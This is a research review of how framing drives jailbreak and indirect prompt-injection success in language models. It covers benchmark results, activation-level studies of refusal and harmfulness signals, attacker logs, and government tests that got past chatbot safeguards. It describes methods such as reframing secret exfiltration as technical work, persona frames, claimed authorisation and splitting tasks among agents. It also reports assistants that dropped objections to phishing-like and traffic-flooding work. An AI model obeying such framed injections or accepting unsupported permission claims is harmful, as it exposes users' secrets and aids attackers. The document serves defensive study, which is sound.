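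The 13 failures show only that two researchers could not easily write a new page that worked. Automated search can do far better than people. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that the company trained to find injections. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from a public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers.

### Removing the confidentiality policy

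The reframed pages might work by bypassing a refusal, as a jailbreak does. If so, GPT-4o protects the secret because the policy tells it to, and the technical framing keeps it from applying the policy. Without the policy, the openly worded attacks should then start to succeed, and reframing should add much less.

Rahman and Kim tested this by deleting the policy. GPT-4o still leaked nothing on the openly worded pages, and its leak rate on the reframed pages rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. They conclude that the model mistakes data for instructions rather than being persuaded to drop a refusal. It ignores an open request to send the secret because the request looks unrelated to the task, and it follows the reframed version because that looks like part of the task.

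The experiment supports this reading but does not prove it. With 160 trials in each condition, the test could have missed an effect even if the policy prevented leaks in as many as 17% of trials. Deleting the policy also doesn't remove what the model learned in training. GPT-4o may have learned to protect anything that looks like a password, and every page that called the secret a credential failed, which suggests that it did. If so, the technical framing may still work by avoiding triggering this learned caution, which does not depend on the policy.

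Some policies did reduce leaks. When Rahman and Kim told the agent not to transmit the secret in any form and listed several examples, it leaked nothing in 120 trials on reframed pages. When they kept specific examples but dropped the general phrase, the agent leaked the secret in 39 of 80 trials. GPT-4o could therefore apply a confidentiality rule to a reframed request, but only if the rule was broad enough.

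If Rahman and Kim are right, jailbreaks and injections do not share a cause related to refusals. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse, whereas an injection can succeed even if it requests something the model would do for the user. The theory of competing objectives explains jailbreaks better than injections, while Ye and colleagues' theory of role confusion explains injections better.

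Jailbreaks and injections could still share a more basic cause. In both, the model may infer from the surrounding text which action is called for, and framing may change that inference. This would explain why a fictional setting works in a user's request and a technical setting works on a web page, but the explanation is vague enough to fit almost any result. A useful test would apply the same frames to jailbreaks and injections on one model and check whether an intervention that stops one also stops the other.

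### Social framing in tool results

Other experiments use frames closer to those in research on persuasion. Rashidi (2026) tested agents that alternate between reasoning and using a tool in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*. The 20 scenarios involved everyday office work, such as looking up meetings or summarising a file. The first tool's output contained an instruction to take an extra action for an attacker, which Rashidi framed in four ways. GPT-4o mini carried out the instruction in 5 of the 20 scenarios with neutral wording, 11 with a claim that the action would help the user, 12 with a claim of authority and 15 with a new persona assigned to the model.

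Rashidi reports no statistically significant difference, but compared each frame only with authority. The comparison closest to significance was between authority and neutral wording, with a *p*-value of 0.054. Rashidi did not test the largest gap, which was between persona and neutral wording. Applying the same test (Fisher's exact test) to that gap gives a *p*-value of about 0.004, which remains significant after a standard correction for all six possible comparisons. The study is therefore stronger evidence that framing has an effect than its summary suggests, though it is too small to rank the frames.

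The neutral wording was also a weaker instruction because it mentioned the extra action as an addition, whereas the persona version required it before the reply. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the force of the command. The neutral wording still worked in a quarter of the scenarios, so part of the weakness does not depend on persuasive framing.

GPT-4o mini followed instructions backed by claimed authority in 12 of Rashidi's 20 scenarios, but never followed those on Rahman and Kim's page, which mentioned an official audit and a deadline. The wording, the task and the software around the model all differed, and any of them could explain the different results. The success rate of authority claims against one agent is therefore a poor guide to how often they will work against another.

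Rashidi also ran the authority version on Claude Haiku 4.5, which never carried out the instruction. But in 9 of the 20 scenarios it called no tool and so never saw the attack. The other 11 scenarios, which put the instruction in the first tool's output, are too few to rule out an attack success rate of 25%. GPT-4o mini also missed some attacks when the instruction came later in the sequence of tools. The attack success rate fell from 60% at the first tool to 20% at the second, mostly because the agent finished its task before calling the second tool.

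*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) has a more tightly controlled comparison, but on one small model, Qwen3-4B. One agent first agrees to help prepare a document. A second agent then proposes releasing it, though the user has not approved the release. In one version, the second agent's message cites the earlier agreement as support for the release. In the other, it asks the first agent to judge the proposal on its merits. The agreement, the proposal and the permissions are the same in both.

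The appeal to the agreement raised unauthorised release requests from 26 of 60 cases to 58 of 60. In 32 matched pairs, the agent made an unauthorised request only with the appeal, and no pair showed the opposite effect. The control wording may account for some of this difference, since asking an agent to judge a proposal on its merits invites scrutiny. However, when there was no earlier agreement, the agent made an unauthorised request in all 60 cases. The agreement included promises to check evidence carefully, so it may have made the agent more cautious, and the appeal may then have cancelled that caution.

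Boots found no effect of claimed authority, but the test could hardly have detected one. Even without the authority claim, the agent made unauthorised requests in every case where approval was missing, so that rate could not increase. The rate at which it marked unsupported claims as verified could have increased, but it was zero with and without the authority claim.

Commitment also produced the largest gain in the persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues. To test it, they added an easier request to the conversation, whereas Boots kept the conversation history fixed and changed only the appeal. Similar results from a jailbreak and an agent task are some evidence of a shared tendency, although the models and tasks have little else in common.

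*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) compares more types of attack than any of the other studies, with 25 prompts in each of ten categories. It tests them on a set of rules that imitates a protected email assistant, not on a language model. An attack succeeds if it passes the filter, so every category scores 100% when there is no filter. Against the strongest filter, disguised text scores 76%, emotional appeals 44%, fictional framing 28% and persona assignment 12%. These figures show how often each type of attack got past the rules, not whether a model would obey it.

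The headline figure of 97.6% for disguised text combined with an emotional appeal comes from a formula. Wang assumes that the combination succeeds if either part would have passed the filter alone, which gives about 87%, and then adds 11 points because the two methods complement each other. If the filter instead blocked a message when it spotted either part, and the two parts were independent, only about 33% of the combined attacks would pass.

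### Results from newer agents

Newer agents resist injections better, but framing still affects some of them. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on copies of popular websites. It combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injections, each pairing one of seven persuasion principles with one of five technical methods. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. The success rate ranged from 13% on GPT-5 to 43% on DeepSeek-R1.

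Across 540 runs per principle, success rates calculated from the published counts ranged from 18% for shared identity to 32% for appeals to what others do, with consistency at 31% and authority at 24%. Every injection used a persuasion principle, so the benchmark cannot measure how much persuasion added to a plain instruction. The most effective principle varied by model, with authority working best on DeepSeek-R1 and reciprocity on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Appeals to what others do were among the weakest frames in Geng and colleagues' experiment with harmless instructions, so the ranking of frames differs between settings.

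The type of clickable element mattered more than the principle. In a controlled comparison on three models, injections with a button succeeded 46% to 66% of the time, compared with 6% to 9% for matching injections with a link.

Korgul and colleagues also reworded some injections to mention the user's task, changing up to a fifth of the wording. The average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. This comes closest to a test of framing alone, because the planted action stayed the same. The effect varied by model. On the calendar task, the number of successful injections out of 35 rose from 3 to 15 on DeepSeek-R1, but only from 1 to 2 on GPT-5.

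In the benchmark, 71 of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1. If the two models' failures were unrelated, we would expect about 35. The overlap suggests that the models share a weakness, but it may not be a weakness to persuasion, because 77 of the 80 injections used a button.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times. To succeed, attackers had to get the agent to take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave any sign of it out of its final reply. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three most successful strategies, including promises of reward or punishment, worked in 4.0% to 4.3% of attempts, not far above the overall rate of 3.2%. Participants chose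 their own strategies and targets, so these figures are not a controlled comparison.

One template, which presented the exchange as a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that instruction-following training gives the models a shared weakness. The template is the best example so far of a fictional frame that works for injections as well as jailbreaks. However, the count includes only successful attacks, all 63 from one participant, and the next most widely successful template worked in only eight scenarios.

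In the researchers' sample, the 44 attacks that succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that succeeded on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. This pattern is consistent with a common weakness that developers have reduced by different amounts. But participants could adapt an attack from one model for use on another, which would make the weakness look more widely shared than it is.

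Repeated attempts also help attackers against newer models. VentureBeat reports that injections against a screen-using agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would reach 78.6% after only eight, so injections probably almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

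Later models do better still. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% on Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. OpenAI trained the model against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in the test, so the figure may overstate resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Both results show a sharp fall in the overall rate, but neither separates plain injections from framed ones, so a gap like the one Rahman and Kim found could remain among the attacks that still succeed.

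## Evidence from inside the models

An attack success rate shows that a frame works but not how. When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine the computation itself.

### Reading, comparing and replacing activations

A model's activations are lists of numbers, one per token, that pass through a series of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, using the lists for earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in several of the studies below, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

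The simplest way to read activations is with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. If the probe works on new text, the activations contain information about that property, though the model may not use it.

Researchers compare activations by averaging them over one set of prompts, such as harmful requests, and subtracting the average over another, such as harmless ones. The result is called a direction. The similarity of two directions is usually given as a cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. A high cosine is only correlational evidence, since two attacks might produce similar directions just because both make the prompt longer.

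Patching goes further by changing the computation. Researchers run the model on two prompts and replace activations in one run with the corresponding activations from the other. They change nothing else, so if the answer changes, the replaced activations must have influenced it. Steering is a related method that adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts one, while the model runs. Only interventions like these give causal evidence, and even they can mislead. Steering strongly enough towards refusal will make a model refuse regardless of why it had complied, so researchers also need to try random directions and check the effect on harmless requests.

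### Separating goal from framing

Farzam and colleagues looked for goal and framing as separate signals in the activations of eight open models. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite known prompts so that some pairs shared only a goal and others only a framing. With the plain requests included, the dataset had 6,269 prompts. They then attached a small network to each model and trained it to turn the model's activations into two shorter lists of numbers. Training made the first list similar for prompts with the same goal, and the second for prompts with the same framing.

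They measured the separation with η², the share of the variation in a list that the goal or the framing accounts for. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| | Goal representation | Framing representation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by goal | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Explained by framing | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The goal representation depends about twice as much on the goal as on the framing, while the framing representation depends only slightly more on the framing than on the goal.

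These figures need a baseline, because η² is above zero even for meaningless labels when there are many small groups. The collection has about 980 goals, so η² over the whole collection would average about 0.16 (982/6,268) even if the goal had no effect on a representation. The 0.18 for the goal in the framing representation may therefore be close to chance, which would make the separation cleaner than it looks. The 0.37 also overstates how much the goal explains.

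The result for Mistral 7B is uncertain. The main text reports a clear separation, with values of 0.37 and 0.23 for the matching pairs and 0.19 and 0.12 for the others. But an appendix gives values between 0.23 and 0.26 for all four pairs, with no clear separation.

Farzam and colleagues trained a separate network at each layer in the second half of several models and found that the two signals peak at different layers. They hypothesize that models process the two signals through different pathways. Training was slower at earlier layers, so the location of a peak may partly reflect where the networks were easiest to train.

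This modest separation shows that activations contain some information about how a request is presented, apart from what it asks for. That information is enough to build a jailbreak detector. But the researchers trained the network to find two signals and never altered the model's own activations, so the result does not show that a framing signal affects whether the model complies.

### Patching out a user's opinion

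Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, altered activations in a test of sycophancy on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They made a second version of each multiple-choice question by adding a cue in favour of a wrong answer, such as a remark that an expert usually picks it. They then replaced the model's activations on the version with the cue with those recorded on the plain question, stopping once the model began its answer.

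The model avoided the suggested wrong answer 49% of the time without patching and 86% of the time with patching at every layer. Patching layer 20 alone produced less than half of that gain, raising the rate to 65%, probably because the cue could still influence the answer through other layers. Irpan and colleagues attribute the 14% failure rate with every layer patched to ordinary factual mistakes or to the model's attending to the cue after patching stopped.

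How much this shows depends on which tokens were patched, and the paper describes this in two ways. According to the text, the patching covered every position in the prompt. If so, the model in effect processed the question without the cue, and the cue would be expected to lose its influence. According to a caption, the patching covered only the tokens at the end that both versions share. That would make the result more informative, because it would mean that most of the cue's effect passes through the way the model processes the question itself.

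Under either description, patching replaces everything the cue changed in those activations, so it cannot identify a particular feature as the cause. It also doesn't show whether sycophancy and jailbreaks have a common source. Researchers could test this by extracting the change that removes sycophancy and applying it to a jailbreak on the same model. Irpan and colleagues instead used the result as a reason to train models to produce such activations themselves.

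### Do different attacks share a direction?

The best early evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They studied the chat models Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B and two versions of Vicuna. For each type of jailbreak, they computed a direction by subtracting the activations on plain harmful requests from those on the same requests inside the jailbreak. They then subtracted one type's direction from the model's activations while it processed jailbreaks of other types that had previously succeeded.

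Every direction worked against almost all of the 12 to 14 attack types tested on each model, which would not be expected if each type exploited its own fault. Average success rates fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, compared with 57% to 71% for a random direction of the same size. Even the direction from gibberish strings, which contain no framing, stopped all the attacks in the three models where the researchers tested it. Adding the directions to plain harmful requests had the opposite effect, producing success rates of 27% to 93%, compared with 0% to 19% for a random direction.

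The directions also resembled one another, with cosines mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Two directions of equal length have a cosine of 0.5 if a common part accounts for half of each one's squared length and the remaining parts are unrelated. By that measure, the directions for most pairs of attacks are about half shared.

However, the directions may have a common part only because the attacks have the same result. The models usually refused the plain requests and complied with the jailbroken ones, so every direction includes the difference between refusing and complying. As Ball and colleagues note, other researchers had already found that removing a single direction from a model's activations is enough to stop it refusing. Attacks that suppress refusal in quite different ways would therefore still produce directions that cancel one another. The experiment is only weak evidence that the attacks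 work in the same way, though it is good evidence that they end up affecting the same refusal mechanism.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made with 35 methods, on five open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Probes that read the activations at the prompt's last token were at least 70% accurate on every model, and over 80% on three, at predicting whether an attempt would succeed.

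Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and the probes often did worse than guessing. They transferred better only on the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt.

This test uses the same leave-one-out method as the retraining test proposed earlier for attack families, but applies it to a probe instead of a model's refusals. A probe can fail on a new attack for reasons unrelated to the model's weakness. Success rates vary greatly between attacks, from a median of 26% to over 90% for the best one on the Mistral model. Kirch and colleagues balanced successes and failures overall, but unless the balance also held within each attack, a probe could score well by recognising which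 attacks usually work, which would not help it with an attack it had never seen. They acknowledge that universal features might exist that their probes could not detect.

They also used the probes to guide changes to the activations. Changes guided by non-linear probes, which can capture more complicated patterns than a single direction, altered compliance more reliably than changes along one direction. This suggests that a single direction does not fully describe what makes an attack succeed, even if it is enough to block an attack.

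The two studies are compatible if many features of a prompt can weaken one refusal mechanism. A probe trained on some of those features would miss others, while an intervention on the refusal mechanism would work against all of them.

There is also evidence that different models share the weakness. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models and found that a jailbreak written for one model was more likely to work on another if the attack was strong and the two models represented text in similar ways. This helps to explain why the same frames work on models from different developers, but it does not show that role-play and claimed authority work in the same way within a model.

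### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model might comply because the frame hides the harm, or because the frame stops it from acting on harm it has detected. Researchers need separate measures of harmfulness and refusal to tell these apart. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure each in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

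The evidence comes from activations at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last of the formatting tokens that separate the request from the model's reply. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, where it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When the model accepted a harmful request, the activations at the first position resembled those for other harmful requests, while those at the second resembled those for other accepted requests. When it refused a harmless request, the activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. The first position seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

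Pushing the activations along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone could not distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the models had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

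The first of these results is the stronger evidence, because the direction changed an explicit judgement about harm and not just the tendency to refuse. The answer "No" under the refusal direction could mean that the judgement was unchanged, or that the direction makes negative words more likely. A reader raised a similar objection to a post about the research, and the researchers replied that the direction may produce the words of a refusal without any deeper decision to decline.

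In jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak overall, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some types. Persuasion is the jailbreak type closest to framing. Among the persuasion prompts that succeeded on Qwen2, a classifier based on the model's own harmfulness signal identified 75% as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, identified 17.8%. Further training to accept harmful requests also left the models' harmfulness signal largely unchanged, which is more evidence that a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still distinguish them from harmless ones.

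The researchers also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between types of risk than the refusal direction does. This fits the idea that several inputs feed into one refusal mechanism, and could explain why Ball and colleagues' directions transferred so well.

### How role-play weakens refusal

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, ran the most detailed causal study of a single kind of frame. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B on harmful requests from two standard collections. They wrote a harmless counterpart to each request, on the same topic and in the same form, and placed both inside four role-play settings, such as a military briefing or a historical case study. Averaged over the settings, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 41–99% to 0–10%, depending on the model and collection.

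Their measure starts from the difference between the average activations for harmful requests and for the harmless counterparts. Call this difference *r* when the requests are plain and *d* when they are inside the role-play. The score is

(*d* · *r*)/(*r* · *r*),

which is 1 if the role-play leaves the difference intact and 0 if nothing remains along the original direction. With only two numbers per token, *r* = (4, 0) and *d* = (1, 2) would give 4/16, or 0.25. The score is low partly because *d* is shorter than *r* and partly because it points elsewhere.

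In the later layers of the three models where a full comparison was possible, role-plays that overcame a refusal scored 0.75 to 0.80 over the tokens of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the formatting tokens just before the reply. When the model still refused despite the role-play, the score over those formatting tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The distinction between harmful and harmless is therefore still present while the model reads the request, but is much weaker just before the reply.

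The high score at the request is partly expected, because the harmful and harmless versions contain different words and any model will represent them differently. In the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts also came with a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked. That message is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11.

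To test for causation, Chowdhury and colleagues restored the missing difference just before the reply, which brought refusals back to 100% in some settings. They built and tested this change on the same requests, and they treat the result as exploratory. Their later tests used new requests and separately examined the persona, the scenario, and the closing instructions after the request about how to answer. Shifting the activations towards the average without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 13 to 72 percentage points across the four models. The equivalent shift for the closing instructions reduced it by 11 to 35 points. Both tests used prompts without a persona, and the effects were less consistent when one was present.

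These changes did not simply restore the model's use of information about harm. In Gemma, the scenario change made the model refuse nearly everything, much as a strong push along any refusal direction would. Refusals rose by about 75 points for harmful requests and by 87 points for harmless ones.

The effects of the role-play's parts also depended on one another. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38 points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 54, but each had a smaller effect without the other. These results are still consistent with a simple sum of influences like the one Farzam and colleagues proposed, because two influences that are each too weak to cross a threshold can cross it together.

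In Llama, the researchers traced the effects to particular components. The scenario's influence depended heavily on three attention heads in one layer, which move information between tokens. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56 points on new requests, and random groups of heads did not have this effect. The most influential component for the closing instructions was in an earlier layer and, unlike attention heads, processes each token separately. Replacing its output cut harmful compliance by 33 points.

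Even a single role-play prompt therefore seems to affect refusal in more than one way. The evidence comes from only one model and one role-play setting, and the components are only part of the explanation. Copying the three heads' outputs from a prompt with the scenario into a prompt without it raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points. Further tests could not establish whether the two effects later converge on the same components.

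### Does the model recognise the harm?

For role-play and many persuasion attacks, the evidence suggests that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and complies anyway. Other attacks work differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harmfulness and refusal signals for three successful attacks, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows these signals before the model began to reply.

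| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Automated rewriting of the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Request disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona result agrees with the role-play study. With code, the model appears not to recognise the request as harmful, as mismatched generalisation would predict. The rewriting attack is harder to explain, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was strong. This counts against any account in which every jailbreak works by suppressing that signal.

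Persona and rewriting attacks both usually use fluent text that keeps the attacker's goal, so the difference between them matters for a theory of framing. Farzam and colleagues use this rewriting method as their main example of a framing attack. If Chua and colleagues' measurements are right, framing can make a model comply either by weakening its response to harm or by making the harm less apparent. Rewriting may also make the request itself milder, in which case a weaker harmfulness signal would be partly correct.

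Chua and colleagues built the harmfulness direction from 300 harmful requests and 300 ordinary chat prompts, which differ in topic and style as well as in harm. The role-play study avoided this weakness. A request written as code could score low because it does not look like a typical harmful request, even if the model has detected the harm. However, the researchers found similar directions in five model families, so the pattern is probably not specific to one model.

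They also measured the signals over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Both signals were now strong for the persona and rewriting attacks and moderate for the code attack. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model recognises harmful content while producing it, even when it failed to recognise the request as harmful. They think the refusal signal returned too late to change an answer already under way. But they measured the signals without altering them, so it is equally possible that neither signal has much control over the answer by that stage.

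A model can therefore fail in either way, depending on the attack. The attacks most clearly share the refusal mechanism they get past, but that mechanism cannot explain why framing affects harmless instructions, where there is nothing to refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues' three attention heads could help test for a broader cause. If replacing the heads' outputs also stopped a fictional scenario from changing which of two harmless instructions Llama follows, the same heads would be involved in both failures to refuse and framing's effect on harmless instructions.

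## What deployed systems and real attackers show

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the requests, frames and targets. Records of real attacks show which frames people use when they have something to gain. Tests of deployed systems also cover the filters and account monitoring that laboratory experiments usually leave out.

Field evidence can show that a frame sometimes works, but not how much the frame adds, because nobody knows how many attempts went unrecorded and there is rarely a plain version of the same request for comparison.

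### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Coding assistants often log users' prompts on the users' own machines. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected such logs from people it suspected of attacks or fraud. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which Talos published in August 2026, reports that most of these users got models to comply without any sophisticated technique, usually just by saying they had permission.

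One of the most common frames was a claim to own the equipment under attack. Other users described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its software. One user stored a general claim of authorisation in the assistant's memory, so it applied to every later session. Talos found no elaborate encoding in the logs. The logs are useful because the large comparisons of jailbreaks contain little about claimed permission.

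The logs cannot show how often such claims succeed. Talos calls its collection significant but gives neither its size nor a success rate. It counts sessions for only a few cases, with five in one, 64 in another and two very long ones in a third.

Logs also over-represent successful attacks, because attackers who succeed are more likely to continue. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 attackers claim to have permission and the claim works for 50 of them. If the other 950 give up after one session and the 50 hold 40 sessions each, the logs will contain 2,000 sessions in which the model complied and 950 in which it refused. About 68% of the sessions would show compliance, although the claim worked for only 5% of the attackers.

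Some of the successes depended on more than framing. The operators of an attack toolkit called Hephaestus divided each campaign among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the whole objective, and reportedly described the tasks in neutral words. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted. The logs don't show how much of this was due to the neutral wording and how much to splitting up the task.

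### When believing the user is a mistake

A user who claims to have permission may be telling the truth. One set of logs came from someone who appeared to be a legitimate researcher working on a real bug bounty, with a written list of which systems were open to testing. The model was right to cooperate. Talos acknowledges that in much of this work it could not tell whether the user had a client or had invented one to persuade the model. Since Talos had the whole log to examine, a model that complies with such a claim is not necessarily showing poor judgement.

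In the more telling cases, the conversation itself contradicted the claim. One operator wanted to email tens of millions of addresses from several unrelated sources. The assistant objected that many of the recipients had never signed up with the sender, and called the plan close to phishing. When the operator then said the addresses belonged to past users of its own site, the assistant withdrew its objection completely and made up an innocent explanation for the dataset names, which pointed to other companies. The assistant was wrong to let one unsupported sentence outweigh evidence it had just cited.

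In another case, the framing gradually lost its influence, but too late to prevent the harm. A user asked for a tool to flood servers with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network. The assistant built the basic tool, and only then objected, more and more strongly as it became clear that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

Models objected at some point in about half of the cases Talos describes, and sometimes demanded proof of authorisation. They were inconsistent even with one user. In the 64 sessions with a Brazilian Portuguese speaker, the assistant refused to run one exploit against a live website without written permission, but in other conversations it accepted a short claim of ownership and went on to attack passwords. Both the requests and the claims differed between these conversations, so it is unclear from the logs which one changed the assistant's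 response.

Talos's conclusion that guardrails gave little protection fairly describes the outcomes, but part of the reason is unrelated to framing. When one model refused to look for weaknesses in an app, the user switched to an uncensored model, which did the work without a pretext.

### Government tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, ran attacks on AI platforms in spring 2026. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes GAO's tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used platforms at the time. GAO randomly assigned two of them to a scenario involving a bomb and two to an attack on the electrical grid. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that investigators tested each platform only once.

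All four tests succeeded, each in less than 12 hours. GAO counted a test as a success if the platform gave information that would probably let a person carry out the plan. Investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but did not build or attack anything. GAO adds that the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months.

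Every platform's safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them each time. Some responses came too late to matter. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after the test had ended. Two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day, and GAO could not tell whether those deletions were deliberate.

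All four tests succeeded, but Brinsa reports that GAO planned to continue each one until it obtained potentially feasible information or had spent 24 working hours. The result therefore shows what a persistent user can get, not how likely a single request is to succeed.

OpenAI told GAO that three of the 325 ChatGPT responses it had reviewed fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9% per response. At that rate, if failures were independent, a series of 325 responses would still contain at least one failure about 95% of the time (1 − 0.991³²⁵). The investigators may also have assembled much of the plan from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable, in which case better refusals alone would not have stopped them.

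The tests are better evidence about persistence than about framing. GAO attributes its success to common techniques for getting past safeguards but, for good reason, did not publish them. Brinsa adds that the investigators began with prepared prompts drawn from academic studies and from standards and research bodies, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised follow-ups based on each system's answers, and those worked.

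This is what we would expect if developers had trained their models against well-known attacks without removing the underlying weakness. But the follow-ups also came later in the conversation and built on earlier answers, so they may have worked by dividing the request into innocuous parts, which is a different weakness. Readers cannot use the results to compare the companies because GAO did not reveal which platform produced which plan. The companies told GAO that they have strengthened their safeguards since the spring.

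### A product that resisted

ChatGPT did much better in a test of indirect prompt injection, leaking nothing in 48 valid trials. Rahman and Kim tested the ChatGPT product with web pages that had extracted a secret from GPT-4o through the API, which gives developers direct access to the model. They used their own account, gave the assistant a made-up secret during the conversation, put the pages online and asked for summaries. A trial counted as a leak if the secret appeared in the reply.

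Three of the four pages had succeeded in 70% to 100% of trials through the API, but ChatGPT summarised each one and ignored the planted instruction. It explicitly refused the fourth, which was framed as an account-recovery page. Rahman and Kim give no API result for that page.

The 95% confidence interval for the leak rate is 0% to 7.4%. It applies only to these pages, and 40 of the 48 trials used two of them. Because success through the API depended heavily on a page's wording, the number of pages matters more than the number of trials. If each page counts as one observation, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 49% for the share of similar pages that might work.

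Rahman and Kim offer five possible explanations and cannot choose between them:

- ChatGPT may have been running a different model;
- its browsing tool may remove suspicious text;
- a separate classifier may detect injections;
- its system message may be stricter;
- a secret in a reply may simply be easy to filter.

The last of these exposes a flaw in the comparison. The pages were designed to make the API agent send the secret with a tool, but the product test used no connected tool, so it measured a different kind of leak. A newer model is also a plausible explanation, because resistance to injections has improved a lot since GPT-4o. Rahman and Kim conclude that something above the base model stopped the leaks, but that does not follow if they do not know which model they were testing. Running the same pages through the API on several models, and counting only secrets that appear in the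 reply, would narrow the explanations.

The GAO and ChatGPT results do not conflict, because GAO's investigators could read each refusal and adjust their next message over several hours, while Rahman and Kim used fixed pages that could not respond to what the assistant did.

### Robustness of the model and of the product

A product can be safer than the model inside it, because the developer adds a system message, filters prompts and answers, and monitors accounts. Anthropic's most capable models are a clear example. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

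Anthropic's earlier *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one such safeguard, in which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries to Fable on some topics. This happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless requests.

A safeguard that responds to a request's topic should be less sensitive to claimed permission than the model is, because attacking a server is the same topic whoever owns the server. Neutral wording, like that in the Hephaestus toolkit, could still disguise the topic. The safeguard also blocks people who do have permission, which is why Anthropic checks the identity of those who apply for Mythos. Neither the safeguard nor the identity checks make the model itself less susceptible, so if a frame worked on Mythos but failed on Fable, the safeguard would be hiding the weakness.

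A system card is a developer's report on the testing of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This result applies to the product with its safeguards and does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that, with safeguards in place, Anthropic again found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic had widened the safety margin to reduce that risk. When it tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

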